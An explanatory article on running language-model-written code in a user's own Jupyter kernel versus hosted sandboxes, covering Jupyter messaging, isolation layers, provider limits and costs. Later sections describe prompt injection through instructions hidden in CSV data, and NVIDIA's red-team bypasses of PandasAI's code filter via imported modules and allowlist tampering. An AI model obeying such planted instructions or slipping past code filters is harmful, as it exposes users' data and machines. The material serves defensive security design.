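# Running code written by a language model in your own Jupyter kernel or in a hosted sandbox

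## How a notebook kernel and a hosted interpreter run a model's code

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, cannot open a spreadsheet on its own. When someone asks it to analyse data, it usually writes a short program, most often in Python. A tool called a code interpreter runs the program and returns the output to the model as text. A model that repeatedly calls tools and reads their output is called an agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) finds that a surprisingly large share of the agents in use rely on this cycle of writing code, running it and reading the output.

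A program written by a language model can run in the user's own Jupyter notebook, a standard tool for data analysis, where it can use the user's files and packages and has the user's permissions. It can also run in a hosted sandbox, an isolated and disposable machine that the model's provider or another company operates. The choice affects what a bad program can damage and who holds the data, though the two options overlap.

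A harness is the program that sits between the model and that computer, sending the model its messages and passing on its code. Tizkova's *Llama 3.1 with code interpreter in Python*, a tutorial written for E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, shows a minimal one. The harness sends Llama, Meta's open model, a request for a chart. Llama answers with a block of Python, the harness extracts the code with a search pattern, and a function runs it and fetches the chart. Many models return code as a structured tool call instead, which makes the pattern matching unnecessary. In Tizkova's example, Llama never receives the data file and works from column names and sample values that Tizkova typed into the prompt. The example also stops after one turn, when the user gets the chart. In a full loop, the output returns to the model, which can read an error message and rewrite the code until it works.

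### A cell in a local kernel

A Jupyter notebook is a file of code cells, their outputs and written notes. The open-source Jupyter project describes the notebook editor as several programs working together: a browser interface (the front end), a background server and a kernel. The kernel is a long-running process that executes the notebook's code and holds its variables. The core of an operating system such as Linux is also called a kernel; the term "operating-system kernel" distinguishes it from a Jupyter kernel.

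Jupyter's *Architecture Diagrams* show what happens when a user opens a notebook. The front end sends the server the notebook's name and path and the type of kernel to start. The server reads that kernel's specification from a small file and launches the kernel process on the same machine, unless the specification names another launcher.

Suppose a cell loads `sales.csv` and prints the first five rows. The browser sends the code to the server, which passes it to the kernel in an `execute_request` message. Under Jupyter's messaging protocol, the kernel immediately broadcasts a "busy" status on IOPub, a channel that every connected program receives. It then runs the code and sends any printed text, tables and charts over the same channel. If the code fails, it broadcasts the name of the error and a trace of where it happened. The kernel also sends a direct reply marked "ok" or "error", and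 finally broadcasts an "idle" status to signal that no more output from that request is coming. Each output includes a copy of the header of the request that caused it, so the browser can put the five rows under the right cell.

The kernel has no link to the notebook document and just receives pieces of code, as Jupyter's *Architecture* explains. The standard message header includes a username and a session number, but no field for whether a person or a model wrote the code. A cryptographic signature shows that the sender holds the right key, so a harness with that key can send code just as any other sender can.

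A kernel accepts several front ends at once, and the harness can connect as another, whether it belongs to an assistant inside the notebook, such as Jupyter AI, or to an outside program. The harness sends a request, collects the outputs whose headers match the request, waits for the "idle" status and adds the text to the model's conversation. The user's cells and the model's cells then share one set of variables. Because the kernel also broadcasts incoming requests, the user's front end can in principle display what the model sent. But a sender can set the `silent` flag, which keeps the output off the broadcast channel and the code out of the history.

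Variables stay in memory until someone restarts or shuts down the kernel. This is most of the appeal for analysis, because the model can load a large table once and then query it many times. A cell the model writes in the afternoon can also use a database connection the user opened that morning.

Such a cell can reach broadly whatever the user can. Google Colab's *Local runtimes*, a guide to connecting Google's notebook service to one's own computer, warns that code run this way can read, write and delete files and start arbitrary commands, and gives `rm -rf /`, a command to erase a disk, as its example. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes the equivalent exposure for coding agents, where an unrestricted command can use the network, read secrets, install packages and rewrite a project's version history, all with the user's privileges. Code in the cell can also read environment variables,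 which are named values that a process inherits or loads. Programmers often keep passwords or keys to online services in them. Tizkova's notebook loads two such keys, and a single line of Python in that kernel would print both.

A Jupyter server requires a secret token to log in. By default, any logged-in user may do everything, and Jupyter advises administrators to treat permission to execute code as equivalent to every other permission. The project's rules for trusting a notebook's output depend on the question "Did the current user do this?" That question is harder to answer when a model writes the cell and the harness sends it with the user's credentials.

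The server can also stop a cell by interrupting the kernel. It can send the kernel a shutdown request and have the operating system kill it if it doesn't exit, but none of these steps restores files the cell has already deleted.

### The same cell on a hosted machine

In the hosted version of the run, as the guide to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes it, an application sends the model a question, attaches `sales.csv` and switches on the tool. OpenAI's system creates a new machine for the job or reuses one that is still active from an earlier step in the conversation. It automatically copies any file in the model's input to that machine, so the data arrives before the code. OpenAI calls the machine a "container" but defines it as a fully sandboxed virtual machine, a term that usually means something different from a container, with stronger isolation.

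The model writes Python code, the machine runs it, and the model reads the output. If the code makes a chart or a cleaned table, the file stays on the machine, and the model's answer includes a reference that the application uses to download it. The machine expires after twenty minutes without use. OpenAI then discards its files and cannot recover them, and anything Python held in memory is also lost. To continue, the application has to create a new machine and upload everything again.

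Other companies sell similar services. Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* names Anthropic's code execution tool, which runs Python and shell commands for Claude, as a direct equivalent. Hosted notebooks are older than any of these tools. Google Colab, for example, runs each user's code in a virtual machine private to the account and deletes the machine after it has been idle for a while.

The loop is almost the same as in the local run, but the code now has access to the uploaded file and a stock set of packages instead of the user's home directory. It cannot read the user's other files because they were never uploaded.

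### Jupyter inside the sandbox

E2B's sandbox contains Jupyter. Tizkova's tutorial creates the sandbox with Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for starting microVMs (small virtual machines, each with its own operating-system kernel), and a Jupyter server is already running inside it. E2B built its interpreter on that server and implemented parts of Jupyter's messaging rules, partly so that variables would be kept from one run to the next. The tutorial therefore uses two Jupyter kernels. The one on the local machine runs Tizkova's own notebook and holds the keys, while the model's code runs in the one inside the microVM, which doesn't have them.

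E2B and Blaxel, another hosted service, both use Jupyter. Datalayer's *E2B Code Sandbox* documents a Jupyter server for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent to call outside tools. With an E2B account and one changed setting, the agent's cells run in a Jupyter kernel in E2B's cloud, and variables, imports and charts behave as they would in a local kernel. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* lists a Jupyter notebook as Blaxel's default image.

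Shemyakov, in *Setting Up a Secure Python Sandbox for LLM Agents*, builds a small sandbox by hand, in which a web server receives code from an agent and runs it in a Jupyter kernel inside an isolated container. Variables last only as long as the kernel process, and the demo starts a fresh kernel for every request, so a variable set in one cell is gone by the next. Files and installed packages do carry over, because every kernel runs in the same container. The demo checks package names against an approved list when an agent asks to install something, but it doesn't inspect the code it executes, so a cell can bypass the list by calling the installer itself. Shemyakov presents the demo as a proof of concept and lists network traffic filtering among the things still to add.

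Notebooks and hosted sandboxes also overlap in where they can run code. A Jupyter server can manage kernels on a distant cluster. Colab's hosted front end can drive a kernel on the user's laptop, either directly or inside a Docker container that by default has no access to the laptop's files. E2B can run its sandboxes in its own cloud, in a customer's cloud account, or on a single Linux machine the customer owns.

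Who owns the machine, what the code on it can reach, and who sees the data matter more than the product's name, and each can vary independently of the others. A Colab notebook connected to a local kernel computes on the user's own hardware, but Colab by default saves the cell outputs to Google Drive. Someone who uses one company's model with another company's sandbox gives the file to the sandbox company and the printed results to the model company. Even with a purely local kernel, a model that runs in its provider's data centre receives every row the harness sends back to it.

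### What the code shares with its host

"Isolated" can refer to several different boundaries. One approach restricts the Python code but doesn't isolate the machine it runs on. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* describes an interpreter that does this in smolagents, a library for building agents. It runs the model's code one operation at a time, refuses any import that the user has not approved, and stops endless loops. But approved modules can still be misused. The module `random` contains a route to the module that runs system commands, which the interpreter must specifically block, and an approved image library can still fill the disk with pictures. Hugging Face acknowledges that no local Python sandbox is completely secure and recommends isolating the execution instead.

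A separate process is the weakest boundary that the operating system itself supplies, and a Jupyter kernel already runs in one. This process has its own memory, so the Jupyter server keeps running if the process crashes, but it shares the user's files, the network connection and the operating-system kernel. A process uses these through system calls, which are requests to the operating-system kernel to do things like open a file or send a packet. Linux and macOS can refuse some of these requests for a chosen process. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code offered such restrictions as an option in July 2026, while Mistral Vibe had no sandbox.

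A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and network, but it still shares the host's operating-system kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) argues that this rules out standard containers for model-written code, because one flaw in the shared kernel is enough for an escape. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists Docker containers as the most common way to run such code.

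gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, puts a substitute in between. It intercepts the program's system calls and answers them from its own reimplementation of Linux. When a program asks for its process number, for instance, gVisor reads the number from a table of its own and the host's operating-system kernel never hears of the request. Some calls do lead to a restricted request to the host. To break out, according to gVisor, an attacker would have to exploit both the substitute and the real Linux underneath, which have no code in common. The detour slows programs that make many system calls. Work on graphics processors is a partial exception to the scheme, since gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* has those operations relayed to the host's own drivers.

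A microVM shares even less with the host. The code gets its own complete operating-system kernel on virtual hardware, and an attacker who takes over that kernel must still defeat the software that runs the virtual machine. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Firecracker* that cloud companies had until then chosen between virtual machines, with strong isolation and high overhead, and containers, with weaker isolation and low overhead. Amazon built Firecracker to avoid that tradeoff, and by 2020 the software was handling trillions of requests a month. E2B's microVMs start in under 200 milliseconds. gVisor's developers, who are promoting an alternative, say that microVMs still waste memory when idle and start more slowly than containers.

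WebAssembly has the narrowest interface of the five, yet it can run inside an ordinary process on the user's own laptop. It is a compact instruction format that browsers run in their own sandbox. Code in this format can't make system calls and can only use the functions that the surrounding program provides. Pyodide is a version of Python in this format. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* proposes using it to move model-written code off a company's server and into each user's browser tab, where a bad program can harm little beyond the tab.

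All of these boundaries protect the host, but they do much less to protect what is inside the sandbox. gVisor's developers say that an attacker who controls the sandboxed program can still access everything the sandbox has permission to use. If a customer table is in a microVM with an open internet connection, the code can send the table anywhere. Preventing that requires a separate control on egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox, typically an allowlist of addresses the code may contact.

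### Where the harm comes from

The plainest source of harm is a mistake. The model means to tidy up temporary files and deletes the wrong folder. Hugging Face rates the risk as low but reports that models have attempted dangerous commands while trying to help. (It also lists a model that someone has deliberately corrupted, and considers that extremely unlikely with well-known models from reputable suppliers.)

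An attacker can carry out prompt injection without access to the computer. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) defines the indirect form as an attack in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in content it reads during normal work. The attack can cause a command to run or a secret to leak. In data analysis, the instructions can be in the data itself. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tests instructions planted in ordinary CSV and JSON files, among other places, including a table of company departments. For example, a model might write a cell that prints the first five rows of a table. If the third row contains a sentence addressed to the model, the output returns that sentence to the model as ordinary text. A person looking at the same data may not notice the sentence, because Unicode has invisible characters that can spell out a whole message.

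The remaining source is a hostile user who deliberately asks the model for harmful code or talks it into writing some. This is rarely a concern on a personal laptop, since the user would be attacking their own machine. The risk is greater on a Jupyter server that strangers can reach. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (Cao, 2024) lists ransomware, data theft and cryptocurrency mining among the threats to shared scientific installations. A company that runs code for the public has to expect hostile users every day. Firecracker was developed for this situation, where many customers' programs share the same hardware, and it isolates each customer's code from the host and from other customers. It does not protect the user's uploaded file from the code, because both are inside the same virtual machine.

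## The case for the user's own kernel

Code that runs in the user's own kernel can start from the work already done there. An analyst who asks a model for help has often already loaded a sales table, fixed its dates, connected to the company database, and set up a forecasting package to use the graphics processor. In a hosted sandbox, someone has to upload the table, the model has to fix the dates again, and the database may not accept connections from outside the company's network. With the user's own kernel, the full table also stays where it was, although any rows the model reads still go to its provider.

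Open Interpreter is an open-source program that lets a model run code on the user's computer. When OpenAI's hosted Code Interpreter was new, Open Interpreter's developers objected to its 100 MB upload limit, its 120-second limit on running time and the loss of all files when the environment shut down. Their own program had full internet access, could use any package and set no limit on time or file size. These figures are for an early version of OpenAI's tool, though its environments still expire when left idle.

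### What live state is worth

Many coding agents treat a notebook as a text file and run its code in a separate process. JetBrains' *We Gave AI Agents a Live Jupyter Kernel in PyCharm* (2026) explains that loaded tables and trained models exist only in that process and are lost when it exits. JetBrains makes the PyCharm code editor and now sells a feature that lets an agent run cells in a live kernel instead.

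The company compared the two methods on twelve machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved all of them with both methods, for $59.09 through the kernel and $67.06 through the shell, the ordinary command line. The kernel used twice as many input tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, but cost less because 98% of them, against 82% for the shell, repeated earlier text that the provider had cached. Reading from the cache costs a twelfth as much as writing to it. The shell was cheaper on short tasks and for the OpenAI models in the test. Live state therefore brought a modest saving for one model on long jobs, and the company that measured it has a commercial interest in the result.

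Keeping variables between cells also improves accuracy a little. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 240 requests, such as finding a meeting time or spotting recurring payments, that required many calls to simulated online services. Some agents kept their variables from one piece of code to the next, as in a notebook, and others started afresh each time. Keeping variables raised the pass rate in all eight matched comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, though several of those gains were within the variation between runs. 61% of GPT-5.4's cells depended on something an earlier cell had defined, and failed when the researchers reran them one at a time in an empty environment.

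The advantage was clearest when a user asked a follow-up question. Agents with Mao and colleagues' full system, which also let them look up a tool's documentation when they needed it, made 4 to 8 service calls to answer it, while agents that started afresh made about 27 to 30. But persistence alone did not save tokens. GPT-5.4 mini used 129,000 tokens per task with persistence and 72,000 without it, mostly because each extra step sent the earlier conversation again. JetBrains saw the same pattern. Two Claude models passed slightly more tasks without the full system than with it.

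How much an agent gains also depends on how it was trained. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on worked examples. In one set of examples variables survived between steps, and in the other they disappeared. The main task was to inspect items with hidden properties and pick the most valuable selection under a weight limit.

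A live kernel helps an agent that has learned to use one. The copy that had learned with persistent variables reached 77% of the best possible value when it had them. When the researchers reset its variables after every step, it reached 61% and used 4.4 times as many tokens, because it kept rebuilding its table of inspected items. With a limit of 25 tool calls per step, it reached 66% with persistence and 7% without, because each reset wiped out a half-finished table and the agent spent the next step starting it again. The copy that had learned without persistence did worse with it, falling from 51% to 23% under the looser limit.

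None of this requires the kernel to be the user's own. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports the largest difference, with 1,213 errors over 150 rounds of analysis without persistent state and 91 with it, and its Jupyter kernel ran in the project's own sandbox. E2B's hosted sandboxes also keep variables. Only the user's kernel has the work the user has already done, along with the hardware and connections around it. The agent began with nothing loaded in all four experiments, so none of them measured the benefit of that existing work, which is probably the stronger part of the argument.

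The state in a user's own kernel doesn't expire, but it is lost if the kernel crashes. When a kernel died, earlier versions of Datalayer's Jupyter server for agents started a new one without telling the agent, which carried on unaware that every variable was gone. Version 2.1 reports that the kernel died. JetBrains advises users to tell the agent to save its results to disk, after a run in which the agent trained a good model but never wrote the file it was supposed to submit.

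### The notebook as a record

People who favour the local kernel also like that the agent's steps stay in the notebook as cells, next to the analyst's own, where a colleague can read, edit and rerun them. One scientist interviewed for *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) described saved computations as the whole point of using a notebook.

A notebook's cells don't always show how the kernel reached its current state. A kernel runs cells in whatever order it receives them, and deleting a cell does not undo its effects. *Plainbook* (2026) describes the result as hidden state. If an agent runs a cell that drops refunds from the sales table and then deletes the cell, the refunds stay missing. Sales totals in later charts are then too high, and the notebook no longer shows why.

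A crash can have a similar effect, because if a cell fails on its fifth line, the changes from the first four remain. *CRANE-LLM* (2026) notes that Jupyter has no built-in way to save and restore the kernel's full state. It cites an earlier finding that about 74% of real notebooks contain cells that can corrupt the state in this way.

Mao and colleagues argue that hidden state causes fewer problems for agents than for people, because an agent's history contains every cell, output and error in the order they occurred. That is reasonable when only the agent uses the kernel. In a shared kernel the user also runs cells, and the agent won't see them unless the harness passes them on. The researchers also list stale variables among their system's risks, and they tested it on conversations of at most two turns.

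The usual remedy is to restart the kernel and run everything from the top. Several of the scientists in the 2025 interviews did this or made a habit of running their cells in order. Restarting and rerunning is also a sound way to check an agent's work, but it discards the live state that was the reason for using the kernel. *Plainbook* tries to keep both the check and the state by forcing cells to run in order and storing checkpoints, so that a rerun doesn't have to start from the first cell.

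### Arbitrary code as the purpose

Jupyter's developers write in their security documentation that "the whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution." They say they don't want to limit what a notebook can do, because limits would make it less useful. The security they provide guards only against code that runs merely because someone opened a file.

A notebook file contains outputs as well as code, and an output can include JavaScript, which browsers execute. Without a safeguard, an attacker could email someone a notebook, and its JavaScript would run when the recipient opened it. So when a user runs and saves a notebook, the server computes a signature from the file's contents and a secret key, and stores it in a database that only this user can write to. The next time the user opens the file, the server computes the signature again and checks it against the database. If it matches,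 the browser displays the outputs in full. If it doesn't, Jupyter removes the dangerous parts of any HTML and doesn't run the JavaScript. The user can then rerun the cells or mark the file as trusted.

The mechanism does not restrict Python in code cells. Jupyter's policy is that once a user decides to run a cell, the code "should be allowed to do anything". A core developer quoted in fecon236's *Security of Jupyter notebooks* says the reader is responsible for looking at the code and deciding whether to run it.

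The policy made sense when the person running a cell had written it or at least chosen it. With an agent, the user may only click once to approve the code, or may do nothing after making the original request. Jupyter also trusts any output that appears during an interactive session, so JavaScript in the output of an agent's cell can run in the user's browser just as if the user had written the cell.

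### A request in Jupyter AI

Jupyter AI is the Jupyter project's official extension for using models in JupyterLab, its main notebook interface. In the talk *MCP*, Jain (2026), an Amazon engineer who sits on the Jupyter Server Council, presents version 3 as a complete rewrite for agents and promises that users will never again have to write a notebook from scratch.

Suppose the analyst types "plot monthly revenue from the table I've loaded" into the chat panel beside the notebook. Jupyter AI's *User Guide* explains that the extension passes the message to a "persona", the chat identity for a particular agent or model. A persona for an outside agent such as Claude or Codex then forwards the request over the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard for connecting agents to editors. According to Jain, the agent runs as a subprocess. It therefore starts with the permissions of the account that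 runs the Jupyter server, unless someone has arranged otherwise.

To see the notebook, the agent uses tools that the Jupyter server provides over MCP, the protocol that Datalayer's server also uses. These tools let it read the active notebook, add or edit a cell, and run cells through the kernel. The agent drafts a cell that groups the sales by month and draws a chart. The chat panel can show a permission request before the tool call goes through. If the analyst approves, the cell runs in the notebook's live kernel, where the repaired table is already in memory. The chart appears under the cell, and the agent reads the result and reports it in the chat.

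Lahari Chowtorri, a programme manager at Amazon, told TFiR that the team had to build special tools for editing notebook cells and a new system to display the changes as they happen. The browser normally holds the master copy of an open notebook. Jain's team moved it to the server so that several people and agents can edit one document without producing conflicting copies. An agent can also write to a notebook when nobody has it open in a browser, which is convenient for long jobs but means that no analyst is watching each cell appear.

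Permission requests don't cover every route to the kernel. Jupyter AI advertises that agents ask before they write files, run commands or use MCP tools, but its user guide says only that tool calls "can require approval". Jupyter AI's *v3.1.0* (July 2026) added a control for changing an agent's permission mode from the chat and a stop button that any persona can support. But in that version permission requests worked only for agents connected by ACP, and support for other personas was still planned. A persona that calls a model directly can use the same notebook tools without triggering a request. When a request does appear, its value depends on whether the user reads the code.

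The agent also has tools that work outside the kernel. Jain lists tools for reading and writing files, committing and pushing changes to a code repository, and running shell commands. He also lists a connection to more than 700 JupyterLab commands, including one that restarts the kernel and reruns the entire notebook.

### Open WebUI and Snowflake

Open WebUI, a chat interface that people can host themselves, uses Jupyter more simply. An administrator enters a Jupyter server's address and a token or password, and Open WebUI sends the model's code there to run. Terse Systems' *Jupyter with OpenWebUI code interpreter* (2025) describes setting this up and asking for the average purchase in each product category from a table that an earlier block of code had loaded.

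That would now require loading the table again. Open WebUI's *Python Code Execution* states that each run starts a new kernel and deletes it at the end, so variables and imports are lost. The model still gets the server's files and installed packages but none of the live state, so this design has much of the exposure of a local kernel and only part of the benefit. Open WebUI's default engine, a Python sandbox in the browser, does keep variables between runs that a user starts by hand. Open WebUI now labels both engines "legacy" and directs people with larger jobs to a separate terminal product.

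*Agentic Notebook in CoCo Desktop*, from the data company Snowflake, describes an agent that works in whichever kernel the user has selected, on the same machine or on a remote Jupyter server. When asked what a dataset looks like, the agent inspects the tables already in memory and reads their column names and a sample of rows before it writes any analysis. Each cell it proposes appears with "Keep" and "Undo" buttons, and the user can edit the code before accepting it. In Snowflake's example, the agent runs the cell after the user clicks "Keep".

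The order matters because "Undo" applies to an edit in the notebook. If the cell has already run, removing its text won't restore a column it dropped or a file it overwrote. Snowflake's agent can also evaluate a short expression "without leaving a cell behind". This keeps the notebook tidy, but the step is missing when the user later reads or reruns the notebook, and a Python expression can change data as well as display it.

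### Who decides what the kernel can reach

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent in the user's kernel has every permission the user has. Terse Systems gives the example that if Jupyter has tools for sending email and shopping on Amazon, nothing guarantees that the model won't email people or place an order.

Terse Systems also gives the usual reply, which is to put the model in a kernel with only the privileges the user wants it to have. The kernel can run under a separate login instead of the analyst's personal account, work on a copy of the table, and connect to the database with read-only credentials. The person who knows the data can choose these limits to suit the task, whereas a hosted service offers everyone much the same machine.

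The reply is correct about what is possible but describes what people do less well. The local kernel is convenient because it is already open, with everything in it. An analyst who starts a second kernel under a restricted login has to load the table again and loses that convenience. Some familiar precautions also protect less than they appear to. Giving each project its own Python environment, as Terse Systems does, keeps package versions separate but leaves the user's permissions unchanged. Open WebUI lets administrators block chosen Python modules but warns that the list is a convenience, "not a security boundary".

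Restricting the kernel wouldn't be enough in Jupyter AI, because the agent runs outside it and has its own tools for files and shell commands. The limits have to cover the agent and the Jupyter server as well. 2i2c's *Report from the Jupyter and AI community meetup* says that participants at a Seattle meeting to demonstrate AI tools for notebooks broadly agreed that a lot about security and authorization still had to be worked out.

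Open Interpreter once advertised unrestricted access to the user's machine. Real Python's *Open Interpreter* describes the current program as an offshoot of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It still runs on the user's computer, but it now executes commands inside the operating system's sandbox and has settings for when to ask permission. A single option turns off both protections and is meant only for disposable machines.

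## The case for a hosted sandbox

The main argument for a hosted sandbox is that it can run almost any code, because nobody minds losing the machine. Suppose an analyst uploads `sales.csv`, and the model mistakenly writes a cell that deletes every file it can reach. On the analyst's laptop, that cell could destroy years of work, but in the sandbox it destroys only a copy of one file, which the analyst can upload again. A cell that searches for passwords in the sandbox finds none unless someone put them there.

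A hosted sandbox protects the analyst's laptop as long as its isolation holds, even if a person reading the cell or a program scanning it misses a dangerous line. This protection also doesn't depend on the analyst's discipline. A careful person can restrict a local kernel with a separate login and a copy of the data, but a hosted sandbox starts out with those limits. The sandbox gives less protection to the uploaded table, because the code has to be able to read it.

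### Filtering the code first

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* argues against relying mainly on checking code for dangerous commands before running it outside a sandbox. Text from an untrusted source may have influenced what the model wrote, so an application should treat the code as untrusted too. An attacker can get past such a check with a single pattern that its developers missed.

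NVIDIA's example is PandasAI, a library that lets people ask questions about a table in plain language. It sends the question to a model and runs the Python code that the model returns. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, examined the library while reviewing an internal analytics tool. PandasAI already screened the code for dangerous operations.

The team got past the assistant's instructions about permitted topics with a request that said the work was already done and asked the model to return a supplied snippet. The model returned it, PandasAI's filter let it through, and the snippet ran a command the team had chosen on the machine. The snippet reached a forbidden module through a permitted library that had imported that module for its own use. Hugging Face's interpreter has to block a similar route through `random`.

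In another demonstration, the team replaced the model with a few lines that always returned hostile code, then asked for the top five countries by sales. The hostile code added a name to PandasAI's list of permitted names and then used that name. It could do this because the list was in the same Python process as the code it was supposed to restrict.

The attempts to repair PandasAI support NVIDIA's argument at least as well as the attacks do. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and PandasAI's maintainers released fixes within three weeks. In November the maintainers confirmed that the fixes stopped the original demonstration, and five days later NVIDIA sent them a new one that still worked. The maintainers also added a second model to judge whether code is safe, but NVIDIA expects attackers to get around that too. They also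 added an extension that runs the code in a container.

Problems with one library don't prove that every filter fails, and NVIDIA still recommends filters as an extra layer. NVIDIA also argues for isolation in general, which a company can set up on its own machines, and assumes an attacker who can influence what the model reads. An analyst working alone on trusted data mostly has to worry about mistakes, some of which a filter can catch.

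*Thyme* (2025), a research project in which a model writes code to process images, used a simple filter of this kind. It scanned each program for operations such as remove, unlink, move and rename, and refused to run any program that contained them. It also stopped any program that ran for more than ten seconds. The paper says these measures help isolate the code from the local system, but this overstates the protection. A program can still ruin a file by overwriting it, which uses none of these operations. A scan for the bare word "rename" would also block the ordinary pandas command for renaming a column.

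In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) tested how well fourteen models write programs that simulate electricity grids. Their harness gave the code a working directory and redirected its output files there. It also removed commands that would shut down Python and stopped each benchmark task after 60 seconds. They acknowledge that these mechanisms protected the experiment but "do not form a security boundary". The benchmark programs ran in the same process as the harness, with the same privileges. Nothing cut off the network, restricted the code to approved files or capped its memory use.

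For real use, Wu and colleagues recommend a container or virtual machine with the network off by default, write access only to a scratch folder, and limits on processor time and memory. They would also keep a filter that rejects calls outside the simulation library's documented functions.

They also found that, even with their full method, about one in five programs that produced an acceptable number had not carried out the requested analysis. No sandbox addresses this problem, so an analyst who uses one still has to check what the code calculated.

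### Checking each statement as it runs

A better filter might make the separate machine less necessary. In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) describe such a filter, developed at the bank Capital One. They object that sandboxes add overhead, especially when every request gets a new container, and that securing their network access adds complexity.

STELP first parses the program into a syntax tree, a structure in which each assignment, loop or function call is a separate node. It checks the tree against a list of permitted kinds of statement. If the program passes, STELP executes the tree one node at a time. It checks that each function is on the approved list before calling it, and counts how often each loop repeats. Calls to outside tools go through a separate service with time limits. When STELP blocks a program, another model turns the error log into advice, and the original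 model tries again.

STELP addresses part of NVIDIA's objection because it blocks whatever its user hasn't approved, so an attacker can't use a command just because the developers forgot to ban it.

Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 harmless programs from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, and 470 altered versions. A model had inserted a fault into each altered version, such as an endless loop or an attempt to read a system file, and people had checked the results. STELP blocked all 470 altered programs and correctly ran 98.1% of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for suspicious patterns, blocked 68% of the altered programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones. On a separate set of programs, STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to the running time, though one program took 520 milliseconds longer.

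The drawback is that STELP restricted what programs could do. The tested configuration permitted eight modules from Python's standard library and did not permit pandas. It also left out Python's ordinary function for opening files, so a program could not have read `sales.csv`. STELP limited each run to 200 milliseconds and each loop to 100,000 repetitions.

Shinde and colleagues chose these permissions by hand as the minimum that the harmless programs needed, then measured STELP on those same programs. Calls to functions that weren't on the list caused 311 of the 470 blocks. This is good evidence that a very short list stops nearly everything else, but weaker evidence about a list long enough for data analysis. The inserted faults were also mostly crude, not attacks refined to get past STELP.

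A user could add pandas to the list, but it is a large library that imports others, which is how the attack on PandasAI reached a forbidden module. STELP seems better suited to an agent that makes a few calls to approved tools, such as the flight-booking agent in the paper. A sandbox can let the model use all of pandas without anyone reviewing every function in it. Shinde and colleagues recommend several layers of defence and say STELP can work alongside existing defences.

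### What the providers offer

Hosted sandboxes differ a good deal in what they allow. OpenAI has its original Code Interpreter and a newer sandbox for agents built with its Agents API. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a sandbox that runs Python and shell commands for Claude. Google's *Code execution* documents a simple tool, and its *Environments in managed agents* describes a full Linux machine for agents, which is still in preview. The OpenAI prices below come from its current price list, *Flagship models*.

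| Service | Memory and processors | Outbound network | Extra packages | Time limits | Price of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Code Interpreter | 1 GB by default; 4, 16 or 64 GB on request | Off by default | Over the network, if allowed | Everything lost after 20 idle minutes | $0.03 (1 GB) to $1.92 (64 GB) per 20 minutes |
| OpenAI Agents API sandbox | 4 GB and 2 processors by default; up to 16 GB and 4 | On by default | Yes, chosen at set-up | Deletion possible after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals | Standard container rates |
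| Anthropic code execution tool | 5 GiB and 1 processor | None | No | 90 seconds per Python cell in programmatic tool calling; expires after 30 days | $0.05 an hour after 1,550 free hours a month |
| Google code execution | Not listed | Not listed | No | 30 seconds of running time | No charge beyond tokens |
| Google managed-agent sandbox | 16 GB and 4 processors | On by default | Yes | Stops after 15 idle minutes; kept for 7 days | Free during the preview |

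Programmatic tool calling, in Anthropic's row, means that Claude's code can call the application's other tools from inside the sandbox.

The network column matters most for security, and companies are inconsistent even across their own products. OpenAI gives the containers behind its hosted shell tool no outbound access by default. To allow it, an administrator has to approve addresses for the whole organisation, and the developer has to ask for access in the request. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's tools through its Azure cloud, provides no outbound access at all. But in the newer Agents API sandbox, the network is on unless the developer turns it off.

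Google's developer and business products also differ in their default network access. Schmid's *Gemini Managed Agents* describes unrestricted outbound access as the default for developers. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes the business version as starting with the network off.

Code in a sandbox with network access can still send the uploaded table to a third party. An analyst who only needs to process an uploaded file can prevent this by turning the network off, which takes one setting in either company's agent sandbox.

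An allowlist can be a middle course, but some are stricter than others. OpenAI's Agents API accepts up to 100 exact host names and no wildcards, and if an address redirects to another host, that host needs its own entry. Google accepts wildcards. One example in its documentation lists GitHub's address, to attach a password to requests for GitHub, but also includes an asterisk that matches every other site, so the list blocks nothing.

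Both companies can also keep such passwords outside the sandbox. In Google's design, the code sends a request without a key, and a proxy adds the key on the way out if the request is going to the right address. The code never has the key, so it can't print or copy it. But it can still misuse the account, for example by deleting records if the key allows that.

A provider can change what its hosted sandbox allows without much notice. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) found in January that the sandbox behind the ChatGPT app had gained these abilities over the previous few months, but could find no documentation for them.

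### What a session costs

Suppose the analyst's table needs the 4 GB version of Code Interpreter, and the work takes 50 minutes. OpenAI charges $0.12 for each 20-minute session, so three sessions cost $0.36. According to the price list, eligible sessions will be billed by the minute, with a five-minute minimum, which would bring the cost down to $0.30. The 64 GB version would cost $5.76 for the three sessions, or about $46 for an eight-hour day.

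Fifty minutes on Anthropic's machine costs about four cents, or nothing while the organisation is within its monthly allowance, which is enough to keep two containers running around the clock. Anthropic charges for at least five minutes at a time. If a request includes files, it charges even when Claude runs no code, because it has already loaded the files onto the machine. Running code is free in requests that include the current web search or web fetch tools.

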